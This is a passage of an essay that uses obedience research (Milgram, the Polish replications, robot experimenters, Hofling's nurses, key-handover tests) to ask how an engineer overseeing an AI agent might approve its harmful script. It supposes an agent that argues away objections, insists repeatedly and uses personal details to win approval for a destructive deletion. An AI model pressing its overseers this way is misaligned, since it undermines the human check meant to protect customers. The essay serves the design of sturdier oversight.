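Burger and two colleagues later analysed what his participants had said during and after the sessions, and Jarrett (2011) summarises the results in *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies*. Participants who expressed a sense of responsibility for their actions were the least likely to go past 150 volts. Those who voiced concern about the learner needed more prods but went past 150 volts just as often as the others. An engineer might likewise write several worried comments under a script and then approve it, so her manager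 shouldn't take the comments as a sign that the check is working.

### The Polish experiments

Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb, psychologists at SWPS University in Poland, have run a series of experiments with the shortened procedure. Grzyb says in a Holistic News interview, *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*, that about 700 people took part in 15 variations over nearly a decade. The researchers wanted to find out what makes people less obedient, which the engineer's employer also needs to know.

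| Experiment | Situation | Pressed all ten switches |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | All participants | 90% of 80 |
| 2024 | Experimenter in the room | 69 of 80 |
| 2024 | Experimenter elsewhere | 59 of 80 |
| 2024 | Learner in the room | 57 of 80 |
| 2024 | Learner elsewhere | 70 of 80 |
| 2025 | Participant only tested the learner | 36 of 40 |
| 2025 | Participant taught the learner first | 31 of 40 |

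The years given for the last two experiments are publication years. *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which the team ran in 2015 with 40 men and 40 women aged 18 to 69. Ninety percent obeyed, so only eight people refused. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology notes that three times as many people refused when the learner was a woman, but that means six refusals against two, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the difference.

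The gap between the Polish 90% and Burger's 70% doesn't show that Poles are more obedient than Americans. The Polish team counted everyone who pressed the tenth switch, marked 150 volts. Burger counted only those who were willing to go on after pressing it and hearing the learner demand his release. In the 2025 experiment, the Polish team cut that demand to spare the participants, so the learner only grunted and cried out in pain. The fairest comparison for that experiment is probably Milgram's first version, in which the learner made no spoken protest and all 40 participants went past 150 volts.

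The 2024 experiment by Dolinski and Grzyb included an arrangement Milgram never tested, in which the learner was in the room with the participant and the experimenter was elsewhere. They randomly assigned 160 people to the four combinations of experimenter present or absent and learner present or absent. As in Milgram's data, obedience was higher with the experimenter in the room and lower with the learner in the room. This evidence is stronger than Milgram's because it comes from a single experiment that varied both factors, and because half of the participants were women.

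The effects were moderate. An absent experimenter lowered obedience from 86% to 74%, and a present learner lowered it from 88% to 71%. The counts, which come from SWPS University's summary, are slightly inconsistent. Both comparisons cover the same 160 people, but one adds up to 128 obedient participants and the other to 127. The learner's effect is large enough that this doesn't matter, but the experimenter's effect is so close to the usual threshold for statistical significance that a difference of one person could decide whether it is significant.

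Doliński says participants were especially likely to spare the learner when he was in the room and the experimenter wasn't. This suggests the two protections work better together than separately. If so, it would help if the engineer's company kept the agent's messages from her while she decides and showed her whose records will disappear. The company shouldn't expect too much from this, though, because most participants obeyed even when the learner sat beside them.

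In the 2025 experiment, half the participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables before testing him. The other half only tested him, as in Milgram's original. Grzyb and Dolinski expected the teachers to feel partly responsible for his mistakes and therefore be less willing to punish them. Nine of the 40 teachers refused, compared with four of the 40 participants who only tested him, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The odds of refusing were 2.6 times as high among the teachers, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 9.3.

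The experimenter did have to use statistically significantly more prods with the teachers. Grzyb and Dolinski take this as a sign that more of the teachers would have refused if the session had continued, because in Milgram's full-length experiments the people who needed prods were often the ones who quit later. But Burger's participants who voiced concern also needed more prods, and they were no more likely to stop by 150 volts. The extra prods therefore show that teaching made people more reluctant, but it is less clear that they would have gone on to refuse. The paper's remark that a few minutes of teaching "tremendously influenced" behaviour is much too strong for these results.

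Even if the effect is real, time spent with the learner could have caused it. Grzyb and Dolinski think this unlikely, because participants in some of their other studies had filled in questionnaires beside the learner, and sometimes chatted with him, yet obeyed as much as usual. But Grzyb told Holistic News that the most effective way to lower obedience was to create a sense of unity between participant and learner, which the team did with a questionnaire of eight statements. Feeling connected to the learner may therefore lower obedience, even though sitting with him apparently doesn't. If so, an engineer who helped customers set up their records might guard those records better than one who has only seen them as rows in a table. This guess is worth testing, but the 2025 result supports it only weakly.

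### A robot in the experimenter's place

In all of the studies above, a person gave the orders. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) compared a professor with a humanoid robot, using the same ten-switch procedure and 20 participants for each. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 of the 20 participants in each group pressed every switch. The two who refused the professor did so at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who refused the robot did so at the eighth.

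The experiment clearly shows that people will sometimes do what they believe will hurt another person when a robot instructs them to. It provides much weaker evidence on whether a robot has as much authority as a professor. With 20 people in each group, the true obedience rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Obedience to the professor was also so high that obedience to the robot could hardly have been higher.

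In a later experiment from the same university, *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) replaced the shocks with a dull office task. People changed the extensions of computer files under the supervision of either a human or Pepper, a humanoid robot. If they paused for more than ten seconds, the supervisor urged them to go on. Obedience was 63% under the robot and 75% under the human. According to SWPS University, people changed an average of 224 files for the robot and 355 for the human, and took 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the human. The 12-point gap in obedience could be due to chance if each group had 40 people, the usual size in the Polish shock experiments. The difference in work done is stronger evidence that the robot had less influence.

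Researchers in Canada had devised the file task about a decade earlier and found a much wider gap, with 46% of participants obeying a small robot and 86% obeying a human. *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), the researchers' article for the World Economic Forum, describes participants arguing with the robot, proposing compromises and trying to reason with it. Many then carried on with the task, although they knew they could leave and some had mentioned this while arguing. A few said afterwards that they had followed the robot even though they thought it might be broken. The engineer might do the same with an agent she suspects is malfunctioning, especially if there is no obvious way to report the fault and pause the request.

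The agent's position differs from that of these robots. The university had put the robot in charge of the session, and the participants had come to follow instructions. The agent works for the engineer's company, normally has no rank over her and needs her permission. The finding that carries over best is that a machine can hold authority an institution has granted it. If the head of engineering announces that the agent now runs the clean-up and staff should do as it asks, they may give its requests much of the weight they would give a human coordinator's. The robot studies give no such reason to expect obedience to an agent that nobody has put in charge.

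The robot also stood in the room, whereas the agent sends text, and the Polish and American results both suggest that people obey a distant authority less. But the robot in the shock experiment followed a script. An agent built on a language model can read the engineer's objections and answer each one specifically, for as long as she is willing to read the replies. The rate at which participants obeyed the robot is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what such an agent could achieve.

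A subordinate agent may not be less persuasive than one in charge. In an experiment at the University of Toronto, Shane Saunderson had Pepper help 32 volunteers with simple tasks such as remembering sequences. Pepper was the experimenter for some volunteers and had less authority with others, whom it persuaded more. People may resent a machine that acts like a boss but take its advice when it acts like a colleague. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi suggest, however, that people in the superior position find it easier to treat a robot as just a robot and reject its unexpected requests faster. The two ideas are compatible, because a colleague is not a subordinate. They imply that the engineer would find it easier to turn the agent down if her screen presented it as a tool awaiting her decision than if it appeared in the team's channel with a name and a photograph, like everyone else.

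## Why people went on: four explanations and the protections each implies

The engineer's employer could hold her personally answerable for what she approves, give the decision to someone who doesn't mind whether the clean-up gets done, make it easier for her to say no, or show her more clearly what the script will destroy. Which of these would help depends on why people in the experiments kept pressing the switches, and psychologists still disagree about that. Each of the four main explanations points to a different protection, but that link is an inference, because the researchers were explaining behaviour in a laboratory and didn't test protections on people who supervise AI.

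### Handing responsibility to the authority

Milgram's own explanation, in his 1974 book, is that people normally direct their own behaviour but can enter an "agentic state" under an authority. In this state, they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible for the result. (Here the agent is the human, not an AI.) They may be very distressed and still feel unable to withdraw. An engineer in this state would think of the script as her manager's decision and of her click as a formality.

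The best evidence that people hand over responsibility is probably the condition in which an actor pressed the switch, where 37 of 40 participants went to the end and then held the actor responsible. But Milgram also asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski report that those who had refused saw themselves as mainly responsible, while those who had obeyed blamed the experimenter only slightly more than themselves. If the obedient participants had handed over responsibility, they should have assigned the experimenter a much larger share.

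Grzyb and Dolinski defend Milgram's explanation by arguing that people gave these answers afterwards, when they'd had time to blame themselves, and may have felt differently at the machine. Their argument is reasonable, but it also weakens the evidence for Milgram's explanation, because the 37 participants blamed the actor afterwards too.

In a more recent experiment, an experimenter told people to destroy bugs in a task that only appeared to kill them (Götz, Mitschke and Eder, 2023, *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*). According to a summary by the University of Regensburg (2023), those who obeyed became more physiologically aroused afterwards and admitted responsibility for the deaths. This suggests that people can accept responsibility and obey anyway. The university also concludes that unclear responsibility can't explain their obedience, which goes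 too far because they were asked about responsibility after the task.

Milgram's explanation implies making the engineer personally answerable, for instance by recording her name and her reasons beside each approval. Burger's participants who expressed responsibility were the least likely to continue, which is mildly encouraging, although people who already intended to stop may have talked that way. But if her employer blames her for wrongful approvals and never for wrongful refusals, her safest course is to refuse anything unfamiliar.

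### Believing in the project

Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think Milgram's participants were much less passive. In their account, called engaged followership, people continue because they identify with the project and the person leading it. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), they argue that tyranny may depend on people identifying with authorities who present vicious acts as virtuous, rather than on blind conformity. Milgram's participants would then have gone on because they wanted to help science more than they wanted to help the learner.

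If this is right, the overseer most at risk is one who shares the AI's stated goal. Suppose the engineer has complained for months about the cluttered database. The agent only needs to present the script as the way to finish the job, without threatening or nagging her. Companies may often choose such people to approve changes, because the team that wants a change usually understands it best.

Reicher, Haslam and a colleague tested the idea by asking people to read about Milgram's conditions and estimate how far a participant would identify with each side. Obedience was higher in the conditions where raters expected more identification with the experimenter and with science. Grzyb and Dolinski object that the social psychologists among the raters expected participants in the baseline version to identify more with the learner, yet 62.5% obeyed. This is a problem for the claim that people follow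 whichever side they identify with more, but not for the correlation, which could hold even if the raters overestimated identification with the learner in every condition. A bigger weakness is that the social psychologists probably knew Milgram's results before they made their estimates.

Experiments have given this explanation mixed support. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022) found in two online studies that people follow unpleasant instructions for longer when the research seems more typical of science, but a third failed to replicate the effect. Grzyb, Dolinski and colleagues (2025) ran the shock procedure as a purely commercial marketing test and found obedience just as high as when they presented it as science. This is strong evidence against devotion to science as the main motive, though participants might also want a company's test to go well.

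Grzyb and Dolinski also point out that participants were under great stress and that the experimenter often had to push them, which is odd if they were willing followers. But people can want a project to succeed and still hate what it requires of them. So engaged followership may explain some but not most of the obedience. The protection it implies is to choose a gatekeeper who gains nothing from the script, or who has her own reasons to care about the customers.

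### Avoiding a scene

An engineer could feel fully responsible, have no enthusiasm for the clean-up, and still approve the script because refusing would be embarrassing. Nestar Russell and Raphaël Künstler (2024) explain much of the obedience in Milgram's laboratory this way. A participant who wanted to stop normally had to defy the experimenter to his face. Milgram himself had written that participants dreaded appearing "arrogant, untoward, and rude".

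To support this explanation, Künstler sorted Milgram's conditions by whether a participant had to start a direct clash with the experimenter to stop. Completion averaged 54.61% in the conditions that required a clash and 11.25% in those that didn't. Grzyb and Dolinski report that this difference is statistically significant and call the explanation promising.

The gap is striking, but Künstler sorted the conditions decades after Milgram published the results. Someone who already knows which rates are low can easily group them together without meaning to. The average also depends heavily on which conditions count as free of a clash. The condition where participants chose the shock level (2.5%) and the one where a peer gave orders on his own initiative (20%) average exactly 11.25%. Adding the two conditions in which the experimenter left and gave orders by telephone or on a recording would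 raise the average to about 21%. That is still far below 54.61%, so obedience is probably lower without a clash, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Participants who chose the level themselves were also under no pressure to raise it, which may explain the low rate better than the absence of a clash with the experimenter does. A fairer test would keep the experimenter's instructions the same and give half the participants a button that ends the session without their having to say anything.

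Recordings of the sessions offer some independent support. Kaposi, in *‘Please continue’*, found that participants quit as soon as they perceived the experimenter as rude. They may no longer have felt they owed him politeness. Refusing could also take great persistence. Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram’s Obedience Studies*, cites a session in which the experimenter insisted 26 times that the participant continue. An AI agent could insist as often without tiring or feeling awkward.

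It is less clear that people mind being rude to software. The engineer may find it easier to refuse a program than a professor, but her refusal could still lead to an argument with the manager who assigned the clean-up. Dolinski and Grzyb's own model covers both her reluctance to approve a harmful script and her reluctance to refuse. As Medical Xpress (2024) describes it, participants were in an avoidance-avoidance conflict, in which they had to choose between hurting the learner and refusing the experimenter and disliked both. An employer can help by making approval feel worse or refusal easier, and Russell and Künstler's explanation favours making refusal easier.

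### Doubting that anyone was being hurt

Many participants may have continued because they thought the learner was fine. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed an unpublished study by Taketo Murata, Milgram's assistant, which compared what participants believed with how far they went. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, those who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. If belief made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a hundred times. PsyPost (2019) describes an earlier analysis of 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions, in which most obedient participants justified continuing by saying that the learner wasn't really being harmed.

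People who have just given someone severe shocks have an obvious reason to say they didn't believe the shocks were real, so some of the disbelief may be an excuse. Milgram replied that 80.1% of participants later said they had believed the shocks were "fully" or "probably" real. That figure is hard to dismiss, because claiming disbelief would have made obedient participants look better.

Both findings could still be true. Milgram's figure is about whether participants believed the shocks were real, while the conversations were about harm. The experimenter had told participants that the shocks were painful but not dangerous, so a man could believe the learner was in pain and still trust Yale not to let anyone get injured. The engineer could make the same mistake. She may know that the script deletes records but assume there is a backup, or that the company would not let an agent propose something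 truly destructive. Her colleagues may be relying on her to catch the problem.

Russell, drawing on work with Robert Gregory, argues that the participants' doubts don't excuse them. The learner was behind a wall, so nobody could be sure that the shocks were fake, and anyone who continued on a suspicion was risking another man's safety. One participant, whose friend was the learner, told the experimenter that he didn't believe in the shocks. When the experimenter asked why he didn't just carry on, he answered, "I can't take that chance." This is a good argument about what participants should have done, but the employer also needs to know how doubt affected what they did, and the argument doesn't show that it had no effect.

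Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) reply more directly in *True believers* that general disbelief can't easily explain how participants in Milgram's experiments and the many replications behaved, or what they reported feeling. Widespread sweating and trembling would be strange among people who thought the experiment was staged. So doubt probably raised obedience but didn't account for most of it.

One of Milgram's pilot studies shows how much a sign of harm can matter. Participants could neither see nor hear the learner, and virtually all of them went to the last switch. Milgram wanted a lower rate of obedience so that he could measure differences, so he had the learner pound on the wall. In the first official version, which included the pounding, 14 of 40 participants refused. The engineer's screen should make the consequences vivid and credible, for example by showing which customers would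 be affected and whether anyone has tested the backup. A red warning on every script would soon lose its effect, because she would learn that most of the warnings mean nothing.

### How a procedure decays

Kaposi and Sumeghy analysed sessions in which obedient participants kept pressing the switch but violated other steps of the procedure in 48.4% of their shocks. These sessions bear on all four explanations. Petrova reports that the violations stayed just as frequent after the learner fell silent, right up to the last shock, which suggests that noise wasn't the cause, even though participants often read questions over the learner's screams.

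This is hard to reconcile with engaged followership, since people who cared about a memory study would have wanted the learner to hear the questions. It doesn't fit a simple version of the agentic state either, because the experimenter had ordered the other steps too. Participants dropped steps when he didn't object and kept the one he insisted on, as people would if they mainly wanted to avoid a clash. They might also have done this if they thought the experiment was a sham. The recordings can't show which explanation is right, because they contain no direct evidence of motives, and stress or forgetfulness could have produced the same errors. Kaposi and Sumeghy emphasise the experimenter's silence, which they think let the study collapse into senseless violence and may have left participants feeling trapped.

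Whatever the cause, a hectic week might be enough to make the engineer stop reading the test results, and she might not start again when work slows down. Her manager would have to check the steps as well as the approvals, and tell her when she skips a step.

### Protections that work under several explanations

More than one of the four explanations can be true. According to Russell, Milgram set out to get as much obedience as possible, so he added pressures such as the payment and the gradual rise in voltage, and used a wall and a machine to make hurting someone less stressful. Different participants probably went on for different reasons, and they gave many in interviews afterwards. An employer that can't tell which reason applies to its engineer should prefer protections that would help with more than one of them.

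Showing her who will be hurt has the broadest support across the four explanations. It reduces her doubt about the harm, gives her someone besides the project's leaders to identify with, and makes approving unpleasant enough to offset the awkwardness of refusing. It also has better evidence than the other protections, because bringing the learner closer lowered obedience in both Milgram's conditions and the randomised Polish experiment. It would help least if she felt the decision wasn't hers. Most people in the Polish experiment still obeyed with the learner beside them.

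A gatekeeper with no stake in the clean-up and no contact with the agent would be protected against both belief in the project and arguments from the agent. She might still assume there is a backup, so she needs the same information about consequences.

Making refusal easy helps mostly if the confrontation explanation is right. It helps an engineer who already wants to stop, but not one who is keen to run the script or certain that it is harmless. It could also help an engineer who is unsure, because a vague suspicion is enough reason to refuse when refusing is easy.

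Of these protections, personal answerability depends most on a single explanation, Milgram's, and the evidence for that explanation is weak. Being personally answerable might make a doubtful engineer check the backup, but it could make refusing harder if she answers to the manager waiting for the script.

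## Hospital nurses and the telephoned overdose order

Unlike Milgram's participants, nurses have training for their task and written rules about when to stop. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and four colleagues published an experiment in which a stranger telephoned nurses at work, claimed to be a doctor and ordered an overdose. Almost every nurse set out to give it. Eleven years later, Rank and Jacobson published a similar experiment in which almost every nurse refused. The engineer's job is much closer to a nurse's than to the task Milgram gave his participants, so it matters why the two results differ.

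### The call from Dr Smith

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, posing as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department, whom none of them had met. He asked each nurse to check the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten, which was a sugar pill invented for the experiment. The label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose, but Dr Smith ordered 20 mg for a patient, Mr Jones. He claimed to be in a desperate hurry and promised to sign the form when he reached the ward in about ten minutes.

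The nurses had four good reasons to refuse. They didn't know the caller, hospital rules did not allow them to give medication on a telephoned instruction, the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list, and the dose was twice the printed limit. They needed no medical judgement to spot any of these. The engineer would be in a similar position if a script reached her outside the normal release process, relied on a tool her company hadn't approved, deleted twice as many records as the documented limit allowed, and came with a promise that her manager would sign the paperwork later.

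An observer hidden on the ward stopped any nurse who approached the patient with the medicine, so no patient received it. By then 21 of the 22 nurses had complied, and only one had questioned who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward. With so few nurses, a 95% interval for the compliance rate is about 78% to 99%. The observer also stepped in if a nurse began to contact another professional, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether a colleague would have talked the nurse out of complying.

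Researchers interviewed each nurse within about half an hour. Roughly half of the 21 said they hadn't noticed that the dose was too high, and the others said they had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. A clearer screen could help an engineer who overlooks the number of records a script will delete, but it would do little for one who sees the number and assumes the agent must know what it is doing. The split is only approximate, because some nurses may have claimed to miss the warning to avoid the greater embarrassment of having ignored it. According to a teaching summary by JoVE, the nurses reported embarrassment, guilt and mild anxiety afterwards.

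They also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. The rule against telephone orders was therefore already mostly ineffective when Dr Smith called. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that nurses will follow outrageous orders, but stronger evidence that routine exceptions weaken a safeguard. If the engineer's colleagues regularly approve scripts outside the release process, a dangerous script that arrives the same way won't look unusual.

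The nurses' compliance is surprising because only 9 of Milgram's 40 participants obeyed an experimenter on the telephone, and Haslam and colleagues found that distance from the experimenter generally lowered obedience. The two rates measure different things, since Milgram's participants had to press 30 switches in turn while a man protested, and the nurses had only to start one familiar task. Another difference is that doctors normally gave some orders by telephone, whereas Milgram's experimenter had walked out of a session he was running. Every request from an AI agent is remote, and distance probably protects people less in workplaces where remote requests are routine.

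### What other nurses predicted

Hofling's team also described the situation to 21 student nurses and 12 graduate nurses at another hospital and asked what they would do. Thirty-one of the 33 said they would refuse, so at most 6% expected to give the drug, whereas 95% of the telephoned nurses set out to do so. According to JoVE, several of the researchers had not expected many nurses to comply either.

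This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The predictions came from a different group than the nurses who took the calls, and most of that group were still students. Simply Psychology reports that the two groups were closely matched, including in professional experience, which is hard to believe when nearly two-thirds of one group were students. The 12 graduate nurses are the better comparison, and 2 of them (17%) did not say they would refuse, while all 21 students said they would. Experience may make people a little more realistic about themselves, but the difference could be chance, since two people picked at random from the 33 would both be graduates one time in eight.

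Even the graduates' forecast was very far from what the telephoned nurses did, and the phone-search experiments by Sommers and Bohns found a gap in the same direction. Learning about the research doesn't seem to correct the error. Simply Psychology describes a 2025 study by Mazzocco and colleagues in which 414 adults read about Milgram's experiment and predicted how far they themselves would go. Telling half of them that 65% of Milgram's participants had gone to the end made no significant difference to their predictions. The engineer could probably read every study described here and still overestimate how firmly she would refuse.

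### The nurses who refused

Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 hospital nurses in 1977 with an order for an overdose of Valium. Only two prepared to give it. The 95% interval for the compliance rate runs from about 3% to 33%, well below the interval for Hofling's nurses, so chance can't explain the difference.

| | Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor nobody knew | The name of a real doctor the nurses knew |
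| Drug | Astroten, which nobody had heard of | Valium, which the nurses knew |
| Colleagues | Nobody at hand to ask | Free to consult |
| Ready to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

JoVE credits the drop to the chance to discuss the order with others. That may be right, but the results can't confirm it, because three things changed at once between the two experiments. The results would look the same if the familiar drug had caused the whole drop and discussion with colleagues had no effect.

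There is a fairly good case that using a familiar drug lowered compliance in Rank and Jacobson's study. A nurse who knows Valium can recognise a dangerous dose without reading the label, while a nurse who has never heard of Astroten has to rely on the label. But even if every one of Hofling's nurses who missed the overdose had noticed it and refused, compliance would have fallen only from 21 to about 11 of 22, or half. To reach Rank and Jacobson's 11%, most of the nurses who did notice the dose would also have had to stop trusting the doctor's judgement. Knowing what too much Valium does might well have had that effect, and so might a colleague who said that the order was wrong.

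The three changes may not all have lowered compliance. A familiar name gives a nurse less reason to doubt the caller, which should raise compliance. But nurses who know the doctor may also know that he would never order such a dose, or notice that the voice isn't his. If the familiar name did raise compliance, the other two changes, involving the drug and the colleagues, must together have lowered it by more than the totals suggest.

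The two experiments also differed in ways that neither team was testing. They took place in different hospitals and were published about a decade apart. Many wards would have stocked Valium, an ordinary medicine, so the later order may have broken one fewer rule. Nurses may also have become less deferential. *Whistle-blowing and duty of candour in the National Health Service*, a history of British practice, describes hospitals in the 1960s that expected nurses to obey automatically and could discipline staff for querying an instruction. If American hospitals were similar and then became less strict, some of Rank and Jacobson's nurses might have refused Dr Smith's original order as well.

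Neither experiment included a correct order, so the 16 nurses who refused may have recognised a dangerous dose or been wary of any unusual telephone call about Valium. Telephoning another group of nurses with an order for a normal dose would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

### Teams and students in simulated emergencies

More recent evidence suggests that having colleagues nearby is not enough to stop staff from following a wrong order. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues in which 48 hospital teams practised resuscitating a child. An actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug treatment for the heart's rhythm, and 24 teams followed the order, even though they probably knew the drugs well. Unlike Rank and Jacobson's nurses, they were handling an emergency with a senior doctor in the room. Teams followed the order more often when their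 members challenged each other poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically, although these are only associations. Two reviewers who both defer to the agent would give the engineer's company little more protection than one.

*A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether students would challenge a senior doctor. Each trainee paramedic or respiratory therapist assisted an actor playing the doctor, who kept failing to get a breathing tube into a mannequin while the situation became dangerous. Only explicit challenges counted, such as telling the doctor he had to stop, because questions and suggestions are easy to dismiss. According to Simply Psychology, 38 of the 59 students (64%) challenged him. All of them had practised speaking up in a critical incident about two weeks earlier, so the rate among students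 without that practice could be lower.

The researchers also gave some students an extra distraction, an actor playing the patient's distressed sister. They expected this to make the students more obedient, but those students challenged the doctor more often. One possible reason is that the sister also questioned the doctor and showed concern for the patient, which gave the student a kind of ally and a reminder of who could be hurt. The experiment can't separate these effects from the distraction itself. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that busy engineers will always be more compliant, and it fits the evidence from the shock experiments that people obey less when the victim is close.

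### Who obeyed and who refused

Only one nurse refused in Hofling's study, which is too few to show much about what distinguishes nurses who refuse. *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders* (Krackow and Blass, 1995) reports on questionnaires sent to 500 registered nurses, which asked them to recall the most recent time they had carried out, or refused to carry out, an inappropriate order from a doctor. The nurses who had complied and those who had refused did not differ significantly in their demographic characteristics or in the circumstances of the incident, but those who had refused reported a greater sense of personal responsibility for the potential harm to the patient. Krackow and Blass consider this consistent with Milgram's agentic state.

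The finding agrees with what Burger's participants said about responsibility, and it comes from real decisions about patients. But the nurses answered afterwards, and a nurse who gave a drug against her better judgement has a good reason to remember the decision as the doctor's. Each nurse also described only one incident, so the survey compared occasions more than types of people, and a nurse who obeyed that time could have refused another time. Circumstances may still matter even though the survey found no significant difference in them, because Hofling's nurses behaved very differently from Rank and Jacobson's. The survey gives the engineer's employer no support for choosing gatekeepers by age or background.

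*A multi-method exploratory study of health professional students' experiences with compliance behaviours* (Violato, King and Bulut, 2020) surveyed 67 Canadian health students. It found that 91% had followed an instruction they believed to be wrong because they felt unable to contradict the person giving it. Two-thirds had followed an authority's instructions because they didn't expect to be held personally responsible for the outcome, and 69% had acted on incorrect instructions because they worried about what the authority would think of them. Half had suffered negative consequences for speaking up. One student wrote of not wanting to "create a scene", which fits Russell and Künstler's explanation of Milgram's results. The survey drew on volunteers, and students are unusually dependent on their instructors' goodwill, so these percentages are probably higher than for experienced staff.

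Holding people accountable also has side effects. The nurses interviewed for *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* worried about legal trouble and their standing at work. They usually checked doctors' orders, often in pairs, but sometimes fell back on routine when the ward was busy. They documented their work meticulously to protect themselves, but they tended to conceal their mistakes and wrote their records to support the claim that they had carried out the orders in full. An employer who requires the engineer to give a written reason for every approval might get more careful approvals, or only records that look better.

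### How close a nurse's position is to the engineer's

The nurse on the telephone and the engineer at her screen are both trained professionals at work, with written rules that cover the case. Each deals with a requester who isn't in the room and has to decide about one action, under time pressure that the requester may have invented. Dr Smith, for example, claimed to be in a hurry, but he also said he would arrive in ten minutes, so the nurse could have waited for him.

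The most important similarity is probably that the request could have been a good one. A nurse who refuses a sound order can hurt a patient who needs the drug, whereas nobody in Milgram's laboratory would have come to harm if a participant had stopped. Hofling's nurses could tell themselves that the doctor knew something about Mr Jones that they didn't, just as the engineer can suppose that the agent has checked the database more thoroughly than she has. Both have to weigh a wrongful refusal against a wrongful approval, so a plausible reason is much more dangerous than it was in Milgram's experiments.

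The biggest difference is rank, since nurses normally act on doctors' orders, whereas the agent has to ask the engineer for permission. How much this protects the engineer depends on why the nurses complied, and the evidence on that is divided. The nurses in Krackow and Blass's survey saw doctors' power mainly as legitimate authority, which an agent normally lacks. But the nurses who noticed Dr Smith's overdose relied on his expertise, and an agent may have a lot of expertise. An engineer who would never take orders from software could still approve a script because she assumes the agent's knowledge of the database is better than hers.

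Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew enough about Valium to judge the order. The engineer is in their position when the agent proposes a change to code she wrote, but closer to that of Hofling's nurses when the change is to a system she has never worked on. Companies are likely to use agents for more and more work that their engineers don't know well. If knowledge of the drug is what protected the later nurses, the engineer will lose that protection on unfamiliar code, where she most needs it, even if she keeps the same authority to refuse.

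## Strangers asking for keys and passwords: social-engineering tests

A stranger who walks into an office and asks for the key has no authority over the staff, whereas doctors normally outrank nurses and the experimenter in Milgram's laboratory was running the session. An AI agent that needs the engineer's permission is like the stranger in this respect. Researchers have made such requests in person, by telephone and by email to staff who weren't expecting a test. Security professionals call this a penetration test, an authorised attempt to get past an organisation's defences to find their weaknesses. Several of these studies also measured how much warning people beforehand helps, which Milgram's and Hofling's experiments did not.

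### Office keys

At the University of Twente in the Netherlands, 31 visitors went to the offices of 118 employees and used a script to ask each one to hand over an office key. The researchers had given some of the employees, chosen at random, a leaflet about social engineering and a small reminder to keep. Of the warned employees, 37.0% gave up their keys, compared with 62.5% of the others (Bullee, Montoya and colleagues, 2015, *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*).

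The warning lowered compliance by about 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 43. That is a useful effect, but more than a third of the warned employees still gave a stranger their key. Jan-Willem Bullée, who ran the tests for his doctorate, told the university that employees often handed over all their keys, including those to their home and car.

Later accounts of the project give slightly different numbers, probably because they include more unwarned employees. Bullée's 2017 thesis, *Experimental social engineering*, reports 162 people instead of 118 and puts compliance among the unwarned at 58.62%. In both versions, the percentages fit 17 of 46 warned people complying, while the unwarned group grows from 72 to 116. *Physical location of smart key activators*, a 2018 article from the same project, also covers 116 employees, of whom 58.6% complied. If the original 72 are among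 them, about 23 of the other 44 (52%) gave up their keys. In every version, roughly six in ten unwarned employees complied.

Half of the visitors claimed some authority when they asked, and it made no significant difference. With about 59 employees in each group, the margin of error is roughly 18 points either way, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result fits with Milgram's, where people tended to obey orders when they came from the man Yale had put in charge. A visitor who merely says he has authority has no such backing. The engineer's employer should worry more that visitors didn't need to claim authority. If an ordinary, helpful-sounding request already works on most people, training her to watch for false claims of rank would leave her vulnerable to most of the danger.

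Saving effort doesn't seem to explain the compliance either. Employees had to take their electronic keys to an activator elsewhere in the building, and the visitor's offer spared them the walk. Yet people with an activator close by were about as likely to hand over their keys as people who worked further away. So making the check quicker might not, alone, lead the engineer to check scripts more often.

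Nobody tested whether a real technician could still get a key from the warned offices. The warning may have worked partly by making people warier of everyone, which would also lead them to refuse legitimate requests.

### A name at the top of an email

Using the recipient's name raised compliance with a phishing email, a message that poses as legitimate to get information or access. Bullée sent 593 employees a phishing email that asked for personal details. Of those who received a generic version, 19.3% complied, compared with 28.9% of those addressed by name. The difference of nearly 10 points has a 95% interval from about 3 to 16.

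An agent that works inside the engineer's company already has access to her name, her current project and last week's approvals, and it can use these details in every message without extra work. The experiment tested only the name, so it doesn't show how much the other details would add.

Age and sex on their own made no difference in the three Twente experiments, but recent recruits were more vulnerable in the email test. The University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) puts the cutoff at four years of service, and CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's summary of his research, adds that young employees with short service were most at risk. Someone new to an organisation has seen fewer normal requests to compare a strange one with, and the same would apply to an engineer in her first months of supervising an agent.

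### The telephone call, and how the warning faded

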